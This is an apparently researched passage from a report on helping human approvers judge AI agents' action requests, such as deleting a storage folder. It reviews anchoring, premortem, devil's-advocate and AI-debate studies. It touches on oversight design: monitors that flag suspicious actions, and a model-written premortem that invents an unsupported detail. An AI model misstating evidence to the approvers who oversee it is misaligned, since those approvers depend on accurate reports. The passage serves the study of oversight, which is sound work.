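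An instruction that pushes every judgement the same way changes how readily approvers refuse requests (response bias), but not how well they tell harmful requests from good ones (discrimination). Suppose a prompt for objections raised an approver's suspicion of every request by 0.45 standard deviations, about as far as the arguments against moved the students. An approver who used to refuse 50% of harmful requests and 10% of good ones would then refuse 67% and 20%. Count approving a harmful request as a loss of 20 and refusing a good one as a loss of 1. If half of all requests were harmful, the average loss would fall from 5.05 to 3.37. If only 2% were harmful, it would rise slightly, from 0.30 to 0.33, as it did with the red warning. These figures are only illustrative, because the students were forecasting an election, not judging commands.

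A third experiment, by Chapman and Johnson, is more encouraging. As Mussweiler and colleagues describe it, participants compared the chance of a Republican winning the next presidential election with the last two digits of their own social security number, and then estimated the chance. The digits influenced people who had listed no reasons or a reason that agreed with the digits, but had no significant influence on people who had listed a reason that disagreed with them. To help, the reason had to contradict the person's own number, so someone with a low number needed a reason why the Republican would win.

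A prompt that always asks why the action might be a mistake helps an approver who is about to allow a deletion, but not one who is about to refuse it for no good reason and needs a reason in favour. Koriat and colleagues avoided this problem by having people choose an answer first and then write reasons against it. An approval screen could likewise ask for the objection after the approver has picked an answer but before the software acts on it, although that would add a step to refusals as well as approvals.

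### Ten reasons can be worse than two

Listing many objections can help less than listing a few, so the effect doesn't depend only on the objections' content. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found this in *When Debiasing Backfires*. They gave 56 students an account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. Each student then listed either two or ten ways the losing side could have won, and estimated how likely that outcome had been.

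Students asked to list two ways the war could have ended differently put the chance of a different outcome at 45% on average, while those asked to list ten put it at 24%. A control group that never learned the outcome put each side's chance of victory at about 55%. The students asked for ten ways thought of more possibilities, nearly seven on average, but were more convinced than those asked for two that the war could only have ended as it did.

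Sanna and colleagues explain this by the effort involved. People judge by how hard it was to think of reasons as well as by the reasons themselves, so those who struggle to think of ways the Gurkhas could have won conclude that there weren't many. The same pattern had appeared in an earlier experiment on self-image. People who recalled twelve times they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six, because twelve were hard to find. When the researchers played music and let participants believe it was distracting them, the effect reversed, presumably because people could blame the music for the difficulty.

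A second experiment measured the bias more directly by asking 79 students how likely the actual winner had been to win. The table gives the average answers.

| What students knew and wrote | Estimated chance of the actual result |
|---|---|
| Not told the result | 48% |
| Told the result, no further task | 58% |
| Told the result, listed two ways it could have differed | 54% |
| Told the result, listed ten | 68% |

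Listing ten objections raised the estimate significantly above the 58% given by students who had listed none. Listing two lowered it by four points, which wasn't significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that asking for ten objections does harm than that asking for two helps, although later writers have cited it for both.

Each group had about twenty students, so even the harm needs confirming. *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, from the same line of research, reports the same harm when people listed twelve ways, rather than four, that a college football game or the 2000 American presidential election might have gone differently. When people attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge, the harm didn't appear, and the result tended in the opposite direction.

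This exception matters for approvers. Suppose the approver has to give reasons not to delete the folder and can't think of any. If the approver is the accountant who set up the firm's billing, that is fair evidence that nothing depends on the folder. If the approver has never seen the billing system, it is no evidence, but it may feel much the same. They may then approve the deletion with more confidence than they would have without the prompt. The exception suggests that a prompt could reduce this danger by offering the answer "I don't know enough about this folder to say". Choosing that answer would also tell the agent to find out more, but none of these experiments tested this option.

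### The later record

The later tests of the instruction described here are *conceptual replications*, in which other researchers test the same idea with a different task. A failed *direct replication*, which repeats the original procedure as closely as possible, is a reason to doubt the original result, but a failed conceptual replication may only mean that the idea doesn't extend to the new task.

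The largest of these studies, *Designing to Debias*, also includes a direct replication of the anchoring bias, but not of the remedy. Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom through an online platform and gave them two fictional decisions from earlier Italian experiments. Participants set the maximum number of days that staff could take to answer emails from citizens, and rated an employee's performance from 0 to 100. Each decision came with a high or a low figure as an anchor. The anchors moved people's answers more than they had in Italy.

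Nagtegaal and colleagues then added a step to the Italian design, requiring half of the participants to state two reasons why the figure was inappropriate before giving their own figure. This shifted the average in the expected direction in all four comparisons, by 0.23 to 0.76 standard deviations. The next table compares the result with that of the used-car experiment, using the gap between people who saw the high anchor and people who saw the low one.

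| Judgement | Gap without reasons | Gap with reasons | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a used car (Mussweiler and colleagues) | 1,043 marks | 347 marks | 67% |
| Days to answer an email (Nagtegaal and colleagues) | 20.0 days | 13.8 days | 31% |
| Performance rating (Nagtegaal and colleagues) | 18.6 points | 9.8 points | 47% |

Removing a third to a half of a bias is useful, and with about 300 people in each group, this evidence is much firmer than that from the original 60 car experts. But the prompt hinted at which way to adjust. People who had seen the high figure had to explain why it was too high, and people who had seen the low figure had to explain why it was too low. Some may have changed their answers simply because of the hint. The designer of an approval screen can't give a correct hint of this kind without already knowing which requests are bad. If the screen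 asked for objections only when a monitor, software that checks the agent's actions, had found something suspicious, the question would work as a warning, but only because the monitor had already separated bad requests from good ones.

Nagtegaal and colleagues point out that the decisions were also simple and imaginary, and that the effect could be smaller in real work. They recommend a trial in actual public services next.

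Participants in studies of criminal investigation are in a position closer to an approver's, because they have to read a file and decide what it shows. In experiments that Barbara O'Brien published in 2009, people read a mock police file with ambiguous evidence. Those who had to name a suspect early then interpreted the evidence as pointing to that suspect's guilt. Having to say why the suspect might be innocent reduced the bias, but having to name additional suspects didn't. This seems to conflict with Hirt and Markman's finding that considering any plausible alternative is enough to reduce bias. One possible reason is that listing two more names takes little thought, whereas Hirt and Markman's participants had to explain how the other outcome would come about.

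In a trial reported in 2014, Sherbino and colleagues taught medical students on an emergency rotation to catch specific errors in their own diagnoses, for instance by continuing to search after finding a first problem. The students did no better than those without the training on test cases designed to provoke those errors. However, they had to remember the technique and apply it unprompted, so the trial is better evidence about teaching people to doubt themselves than about showing them a question on a screen as they decide. It does suggest that a firm can't replace the question with a training course.

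*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) gives a rough guide to how well the early results might replicate. It reports attempts to repeat findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the usual test, a statistically significant result in the original direction, 49.3% of the papers replicated. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications. The classic experiments on considering the opposite are older than these papers, so the figures don't cover them, but there is no obvious reason why small psychology experiments from before 2009 would replicate better.

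In the used-car experiment, the effect of giving reasons on the anchoring gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27. If it shrank in the same proportion as the median effect, it would be about 0.11. An experiment would need roughly 700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and Mussweiler and colleagues had 60. Expectations based on the original experiments alone would be too high, though the British results do not suggest that the instruction is useless.

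### Where the instruction has worked

The instruction has worked best when people could easily find objections. Nagtegaal and colleagues chose to ask for two reasons after testing three on a handful of academics and public employees, who generally found the third hard. But the absence of a quota may matter more than a low number. In experiments by Koriat and colleagues, the best-calibrated participants could list as many reasons as they found, and they listed about three per question. An approval screen that required three objections before activating the button would ask for the same number of reasons, but it would create more of the difficulty that seems to make the instruction backfire.

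The objection also needs a specific target. Participants in the successful experiments argued against a chosen answer, a stated price, a named suspect or a particular reading of a study. "Is there any reason to be careful?" has no such target and resembles the instruction to be fair, which had so little effect on Lord and colleagues' participants. "Why might somebody still need this folder?" challenges the claim that the request depends on, which is that the folder is unused. Somebody has to identify that claim before a question about it can go on the screen, which is easy for a deletion but harder for a script that does twenty things.

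Time is the condition approvers are least likely to have. The volunteers who wrote out every reason spent about three minutes on each of only ten quiz questions. Writing a single objection took less effort but achieved less. An approver with dozens of requests in one job can't spend three minutes on each, so the full exercise makes sense only for rare and serious actions. The experiments don't show what happens after weeks of such prompts, when approvers may paste in the same objection each time.

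Above all, people need relevant knowledge. The mechanics and dealers each had more than five years of experience and had the car in front of them, yet they found an average of only 1.3 arguments against the low figure, which was close to their own idea of the price, compared with 2.7 against the high one. Their difficulty was appropriate, because they thought the low figure was more reasonable. An approver who has never opened the storage folder's access log may find it just as hard to argue against the deletion, but only because they lack the one fact that counts against it.

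## Premortems: imagining that the plan has failed

In a *premortem*, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why, so they can't just say they have no objections, as they could if asked for one. Managers use the exercise before starting a project, but advice about it is much more common than evidence. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, reports that a web search on premortems returned 278,000 results, but describes most of the research published since 2007 in about a page.

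### Klein's procedure

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) sets out the usual steps. A leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For the next few minutes, everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves for fear of giving offence. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until all the reasons are on a list. Afterwards, the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

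In a premortem, reviewers imagine that the plan has already failed and explain what went wrong, instead of considering what might go wrong as they would in an ordinary review. Treating the failure as past helps partly because it makes criticism polite. In one of Klein's examples, a team was working on a project to supply algorithms to military planners. A team member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting said in the premortem that the software would take hours to run on some laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a much faster shortcut already, which they had been reluctant to mention.

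McDermott (2023) describes Klein demonstrating this reluctance at a workshop. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and then asked for comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events.

Klein's examples are largely about people who knew of a problem and hadn't raised it. An approver usually works alone and has nobody to offend by objecting, so much of the benefit may not carry over to approval requests. For a lone approver, a premortem has to work by bringing new objections to mind.

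### Thirty per cent more reasons

Klein's article cites only one study, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They studied *prospective hindsight*, or imagining that a future event has already happened. According to Collins's summary in *The premortem*, people who treated an outcome as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as a possibility. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington did not assess the quality of the reasons.

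Klein, however, wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out that this is a different claim. A team that goes from ten reasons to thirteen has 30% more, but the three new ones may all be wrong.

Other writers have repeated Klein's version or made stronger claims. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 report by a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, says the technique improves the ability to identify risks by up to 30%. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health study, says it improves accuracy in identifying future outcomes by 30%, which would make the premortem a forecasting method.

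A premortem could change how many reasons people give, how good the reasons are, how confident people feel, or how the plan turns out. Evidence that it changes one of these isn't evidence that it changes the others.

Even the number of reasons a premortem produces depends on what it is compared with. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared it with imagining the worst case. In an experiment with 72 people, the two exercises didn't produce significantly different numbers of reasons. In another, with 82 people and an unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more.

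Having more reasons may not help an approver much. Someone who would have thought of three reasons against a deletion might think of a fourth during a premortem. People also find reasons whether the plan is good or bad, because that is the task. EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site, and every one produced at least 11 risks. Being able to explain an imagined failure is therefore no evidence that a deletion is harmful. A particular explanation can lead to evidence only if someone checks it.

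### Whether the reasons are better

Two experiments compared the quality of the ideas people produced in premortems and in brainstorming, and both favoured the premortem. The first, *Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions* (Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa, 2009), studied how auditors think of possible frauds. Dickinson reports that the 111 auditors identified more risks, and better ones, with a premortem.

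The second is Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which Collins describes in detail. Gallop put 101 experienced managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics, who didn't know which method a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. A risk counted as good if it scored above 70 on both.

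Premortem teams identified significantly more high-quality risks and suggested better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real case in which unlikely and very damaging problems had occurred, and premortem teams were also better at identifying those. This is unusually strong evidence about the quality of the risks, because it compares imagined failures with actual ones. But the 101 participants worked in teams, so the effective sample size is only about twenty.

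Approvers also need creativity less than engineers planning a new weapon do. The most likely objection to deleting a folder is simply that somebody still uses it. Brainstorming is also a weak comparison for premortems here, since an approver could spend the same time reading the access log.

EFCOG's records have no comparison group, but they suggest how much sorting a premortem's results need. Project teams later graded 40% of the risks as low, 13% as high and 6% as force majeure (events outside anyone's control). The premortems missed 112 of the 425 risks that ended up on the projects' registers. Later reviews found these, and they were about as serious as the rest. Each premortem took about three hours, so an approver with only a few minutes would probably miss more.

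### Lower confidence

More experiments support the effect on confidence. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins gave 178 students a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. One group did a premortem, another listed pros and cons, a third listed only cons, a fourth wrote a critique, and a fifth was a control. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

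That recovery makes sense if the solutions were good. Similarly, an approver who worries about losing the folder may feel better after thinking of a backup, but the relief is justified only if they check that the backup exists.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, tried a different plan on 53 students. In their scenario, a university had a possible security breach and gave everyone five days to change their email password. One group imagined that the plan had failed completely, another imagined that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most in the premortem group, the only one to differ from the control group. In a second experiment, with 43 students, people who did a premortem alone lost about as much confidence as people who did it in groups. This is mildly encouraging for a single approver, though 43 people are too few to rule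 out a moderate difference.

The largest studies asked people about their own prospects. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) had 937 people predict basketball playoffs, 708 make fantasy football predictions and 615 set themselves a health goal. A pilot with 85 people used anagrams. Depending on the study, participants imagined doing badly (the premortem), imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told which kind, or did no exercise. Those who imagined an outcome listed at least two reasons for it. The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success.

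Participants who imagined failing also more often attributed the failure to things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. Participants then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing some research or changing their prediction, but the premortem did not affect whether they took it.

If approvers react the same way, they will become less sure about a deletion without looking anything up. An approver who imagines that a freak fault at the storage company destroyed the folder has a new worry but nothing to check. But approvers may be less inclined to blame luck, because they are judging the agent's proposal and have less pride at stake than people predicting their own success.

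### When lower confidence is a mistake

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. Dickinson describes the flu experiment as evidence that premortems reduce overconfidence, but the students' plan was a classroom exercise with no outcome, so we can't tell how much confidence it deserved.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) assumes that people are normally overconfident and recommends premortems to correct this. In its example, someone who is 90% sure that a project will succeed hears ten plausible and serious risks, and might lower their estimate to 70%. Lowering it is sensible if they hadn't already considered the risks. But an experienced manager knows that most projects have ten plausible risks, and may have allowed for them in the 90%. The same guide describes a study in which calibration training made underconfident intelligence analysts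 even more underconfident on some tasks.

The mistake can lead an approver to refuse requests that should be approved. In the earlier worked example, 2% of deletion requests were harmful, so an approver who hasn't seen the access log is right to be 98% sure that each one is harmless. If a premortem lowers that confidence to 90%, the approver will put the risk at 10%, which is above the 4.8% threshold, and refuse every request.

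| Folder | Average loss if approved | Average loss if refused |
|---|---|---|
| Read in the past week (114 of 1,000) | 2.81 | 0.86 |
| Not read in the past week (886 of 1,000) | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| All requests | 0.40 | 0.98 |

The premortem helps with recently read folders, but the approver can't tell which folders those are. Across all requests, the premortem more than doubles the average loss.

### What happened to the plans

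Few studies of premortems have measured how the plans turned out. The most encouraging is *Premortem light* (2016), a field exercise with 48 officer cadets at Michigan Tech. Small teams attempted six unfamiliar challenges, using a shortened premortem for three and their usual way of checking a plan for the other three. With the premortem, teams made better plans, fixated less and made significantly fewer errors, and the course took no longer overall.

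Because every team used both methods, differences between teams can't explain the result. But the 48 people formed only a few small teams. The cadets also had to carry out their own plans, so they knew the details and could change them. An approver, by contrast, often first sees a plan in the approval request.

*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, through premortems early in a year-long project. On average, a team found 17.8 reasons why its game might fail and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Complexity, such as having too many levels, was one of the main worries, but few teams simplified their designs. Teams seem to find it easier to name such a problem than to give up part of the plan. Refusing to let an agent delete something is easier in one respect, because approvers don't usually have to give up something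 they designed themselves.

### Premortems written by software

A language model can write a premortem without taking up the approver's time. Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026) is a published set of instructions that tells an AI agent to assume a plan has failed, explain why, and give each main cause an early warning sign and a remedy. Its documentation advises against using it for trivial or fully reversible decisions. It also says that the 30% figure refers to the number of reasons, and that all the evidence comes from people, with none from premortems run by or with an AI agent.

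*SIMMER* (2026) tested a related idea on models' own plans by instructing GPT-5.4 to foresee failures before writing a plan. Across 100 tasks, these plans had an average of 1.48 fewer failures each than ordinary plans. Irreversible failures, the kind most like a deleted folder, fell by 0.18 per plan from 0.55, or about a third. The evidence for this reduction is weaker, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.35.

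Better plans would leave approvers fewer bad requests to catch. But the experiment had no approver, so it didn't test whether people decide better when they read a model's account of what might fail.

The wording of the instructions also matters. *PreFlect* (2026) prompts a model to review an agent's plan before it runs and list at most two errors, each serious enough to make the task fail. A short list suits an approval screen better than Klein's request for every possible reason. But a reviewer looking only for task failure could miss other harm. If the task is to reduce the storage bill, deleting the folder succeeds, even though invoices stop working.

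*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a premortem prompt that has the model imagine that a forecast turned out badly wrong, first because it was too high and then because it was too low. An approval request could likewise prompt the approver to imagine what happened if deleting the folder was a mistake, and what happened if keeping it was. This might reduce the push towards refusal that comes from imagining only one kind of failure, though it would give the approver twice as much to think about.

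### One line about the storage folder

For the storage folder, a designer could fit a premortem into a line or two in several ways.

| Version | What the screen might read |
|---|---|
| Question to the approver | "It is next month, and deleting this folder was a serious mistake. What happened?" |
| Written by a model from the request alone | "It is next month, and deleting this folder was a serious mistake. Somebody still needed the files." |
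| Written by a model that has read the access log | "It is next month, and invoices have failed. The billing program was still using this folder three days before the deletion." |

The question keeps the part of Klein's procedure that one person can do. Like any prompt for objections, it draws only on what the approver knows, so it leaves out what other team members would know.

The second version keeps only the imagined failure. The approver reads a reason instead of thinking of one, so the 1989 finding doesn't suggest that they will think of more reasons. The model could also attach the same sentence to every deletion, good or bad, so it is in effect a generic warning written as a story.

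The third version includes a useful fact, the read three days ago. It also states that the billing program made the read, but nobody knows that, and a virus scanner may have done it. Imagining a failure calls for a complete and convincing story, so the model invented a detail to fill a gap in the evidence. A hurried approver could easily mistake that detail for something the agent had found in the log.

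The agent could do the premortem before it sends the request, without showing the imagined failure to the approver. It would imagine that the deletion had broken something, work out what might still depend on the folder, and check the access log. In the request, it could then report the read it found there and state that it doesn't know which program was responsible. Better still, the agent could first look up the account behind the read. If the account belonged to the billing program, the agent could drop the proposal without asking anyone.

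## Objections argued by someone else: devil's advocates and debates

A colleague or a second AI model could supply an objection so that the approver doesn't have to think of one. For the storage folder, a model that had read the access log could argue that something used the folder three days ago and that the agent never found out what. This saves the approver effort and brings in new facts. It also avoids a problem seen in Sanna and colleagues' experiments, where people who struggled to list ten objections became more confident in their original view.

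An objection is easier to dismiss when it comes from another person or a program, though. People usually find their own objections at least plausible, but someone else's can look like a formality, especially if that person or program objects to everything.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

A *devil's advocate* is someone assigned to argue against what a group is inclined to do. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began to have an official argue against each candidate for sainthood. In 1990, Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) of how devil's advocates affect decisions. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who didn't. This supports supplying objections, but it doesn't show whether a devil's advocate works as well as someone who really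 disagrees.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested that in two experiments. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives Nemeth's own account of both. In the first, each participant joined a group of four to discuss by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. The researchers had written the other three members' messages in advance. Every participant favoured a low award, and two of the other members always agreed. The third either agreed as well, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate sent identical arguments.

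Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, but those who had faced the devil's advocate wrote more thoughts defending their own position. Facing an assigned objection seems to have given them practice in answering it.

One possible reason is that nobody knew what the devil's advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* by having groups discuss a management problem with a dissenter who followed a script. Some groups knew that the devil's advocate disagreed with the script, some knew that the devil's advocate agreed with it, and some didn't know either way. Knowing the devil's advocate's view made no difference. People who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people in any of these groups, including those who knew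 that the devil's advocate agreed with the script.

In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that meeting someone who believes something very different leads people to rethink an issue, and that they can't really argue with someone playing a part. Nemeth also thinks sincere dissent is useful even when the dissenter is wrong, because it makes people think more widely. That helps a group looking for new ideas more than it helps an approver, who would take longer to consider a harmless deletion and might refuse it needlessly. Neither experiment measured how often people reached the right decision.

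In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey measured what people choose to look up, which is closer to an approver's job. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone had privately preferred the same option, and in others one member had preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent confirmation bias in what the groups looked up. Part of the effect came from differences in confidence. This is more encouraging than the finding that premortems lower confidence without making people check anything, because here people also changed what information they chose.

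A devil's advocate may still help when a group already disagrees. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) examined groups that repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. The groups were less inclined to persist with a losing choice when members had disagreed beforehand and one of them also played devil's advocate.

It is unclear whether an AI model can be sincere, but designers can copy one practical feature of sincere dissent, which is that the dissenter could have agreed. A model told to object will object to every request, so its objections are no evidence about any of them. Designers can instead ask the model to judge each request for itself and let it agree with the agent, so that an objection gives the approver information about that request.

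### A model told to object

In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a model that always objects. They asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Participants chose a category, received help from a model, and then gave a final answer. For some, the model recommended a category and highlighted words for and against it. For others, it played devil's advocate, highlighting only words that counted against the participant's choice and suggesting another category, even when its own analysis agreed with the participant. The model was right on 90% of the items for half of the participants and on 65% for the other half. People working alone were right on about 80%.

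With both models, the devil's advocate made participants less likely to accept wrong AI output (*overreliance*) but more likely to reject correct output (*underreliance*). When the model was right 90% of the time, participants made more accurate final decisions with plain recommendations than with the devil's advocate. They were reluctant to keep working with the devil's advocate, however accurate the model was.

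The drop in overreliance may not carry over to approvals. Ma and colleagues counted a wrong answer as overreliance whenever the model was wrong too, but the devil's advocate never showed people the model's answer. Some people may have avoided a bad recommendation only because they never saw it, whereas an approval request always shows the proposed action. Each condition also had only a little over 20 people.

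*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that groups did somewhat better with an AI devil's advocate. In the experiment, 350 people in 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. A risk model gave each group a recommendation. Most groups also had a devil's advocate, which ran on GPT-3.5, a long-outdated chatbot model. It argued against either the majority's opinion or the risk model, and it either asked three questions at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

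Of these four versions, only the one that argued against the risk model throughout significantly raised accuracy. It barely reached statistical significance, and when four versions are tested, one could easily do that by luck. No version significantly reduced reliance on wrong recommendations, the outcome most relevant to unsafe approvals.

The devil's advocate also didn't know how Chiang and colleagues had trained the risk model, which would have been the most useful fact to have. They had deliberately left Black defendants with few previous crimes out of the training data, and the model did especially badly on them. The devil's advocate knew what the model had recommended and could ask whether it was biased, but it had no evidence to offer, and it made no reliable difference on these cases. An objector who has read the request to delete the folder but not the access log has the same problem.

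The groups with the most successful version of the devil's advocate were the most accurate, but they rated their own performance lowest. Some participants decided to ignore the devil's advocate when it repeated itself.

Later work has tried AI objectors in other settings. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) examines whether an AI devil's advocate affects how freely people speak in groups where some members have more power than others. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) applies the idea to design work, which has no single right answer. The earlier experiments are more relevant to approvers, who usually decide alone whether an action is harmful.

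### When a second model disagrees

In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) used objections from a model that had reached a different answer. Their 178 participants judged whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake, which people alone get right at most 62% of the time. A model classified each review and got 8 of the 20 wrong. Some participants saw only the model's answer, and others also saw the words that supported it. A third group saw the answer and those words, and was then told that another model gave the opposite answer and shown the words that supported that one. The last group saw evidence for and against from the first model alone.

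People who saw the second model's disagreement accepted significantly fewer of the first model's wrong verdicts than people who saw only supporting words, and fewer than people who saw both kinds of evidence from one model. The amount of evidence therefore can't fully explain the difference. As in Nemeth's experiments, it seems to matter whether the objection comes from a source that actually disagrees.

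Reingold and colleagues found no significant change in overall accuracy, which is only weak evidence for their view that the dissent didn't merely make people reject more of everything. The result fits people getting better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, but a general shift towards disagreeing with the model could also produce it. For example, if people accepted wrong verdicts 15 percentage points less often on the 8 reviews where the model was wrong, and right verdicts 10 points less often on the other 12, the gains and losses would cancel out.

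The two models disagreed on all 20 reviews, but on only a tenth of reviews in the full test set, so in ordinary use the second model would usually agree with the first. Reingold and colleagues point out that two models can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. If an agent and a checking model each misjudged 3% of deletions, an approver would see a disagreement on at most 6% of them. The checking model would also have to make different mistakes from the agent, because if both ignored the access log, they would agree that the folder was unused.

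### Debate and consultancy

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may be able to pick the right answer without knowing enough to find it alone. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question that model.

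An approval request is closer to consultancy than to debate: when an agent proposes a deletion, it gives its reasons and nobody argues the other side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this point about anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer.

Two recent experiments with human judges found that debate helped and consultancy didn't. The table shows the share of judges' answers that were right before and after each kind of session.

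| Study | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people as judges, half of whom accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 while the rest were sceptical of them. The judges took part in 448 debates and 448 consultancies about whether specific claims were true. Copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources argued opposing sides in the debates, while in each consultancy the model argued for one randomly chosen side. Each session had three rounds, in which the judge could ask questions, and took about 11 minutes.

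Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debates, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancies (lower is better). Someone who always answered "50% sure" would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies. But the advantage of debate came mainly from judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% with a consultant. Sceptical judges improved after both kinds of session, and the difference between the two could have been due to chance.

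*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports before-and-after figures that look more dramatic. The researchers recruited 507 people for experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate, in three turns of up to 100 words per side.

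The judges in the debates happened to start ten points below those in the consultancies, and well below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debates had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to 50%, which is about half of the improvement. Final accuracy was 57.6% after debates and 48.8% after consultancies, a more modest advantage for debate. Taking a vote among several judges raised accuracy after debates to 62.5%, but letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves added nothing.

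Debate was less reliable when weaker AI models were the judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite significant. A firm that uses a model to approve actions therefore can't assume that debate would help the model as it helped people.

### What the judge doesn't already know

Earlier experiments with human judges had found no benefit from short debates. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to answer a two-choice question about a story of around 5,000 words. Some had only the story, some also had short quotations chosen to support each answer, and some had both the quotations and a written argument for each answer. The workers were most accurate with the quotations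 but no arguments. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

One possible reason the arguments didn't help is that they didn't respond to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments, allowed up to five minutes per judgement, and kept only the 16 best of 32 judges. With arguments and counter-arguments, judges answered 72.2% of questions correctly and 20.7% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. With only the story and the quotations, they got 74.8% right and 17.5% wrong. The difference wasn't significant, and there is no sign that the arguments helped.

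Debate has done better when the debaters can see something that the judge can't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters had a source text hidden from the judges. When people argued both sides, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when one person, called a consultant, argued one side. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. When AI models did the arguing, debate had no advantage over a single consultant (78% against 80%), and judges complained that the models rarely engaged with each other's arguments. The newer experiments suggest that later models argue better.

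Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no hidden text, but the model knew far more about topics such as mirror life than the members of the public who served as judges. Across these studies, argument helped when it gave the judge new facts, and much less when the judge already had the facts or couldn't use them in time. In the first of Parrish and colleagues' two experiments, the quotations alone raised accuracy.

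Hearing both sides may matter more than the back-and-forth of a debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared the effects of each, using a model as the judge. On easier questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time after an argument for only one answer, 82.2% after separate arguments for opposite answers, and 82.5% after a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. If people respond similarly, showing an approver a single well-informed objection next to the agent's request would provide much of the benefit of a debate without several rounds of argument to read.

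### When most requests are harmless

In a debate, the models get equal space and one of them is always defending a wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that experiments on consultancy also usually have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time. But if 98% of approval requests are harmless, a model that had to argue against every request would be arguing for the wrong decision 98% of the time, and giving its case as much space as the agent's would make the two look equally strong.

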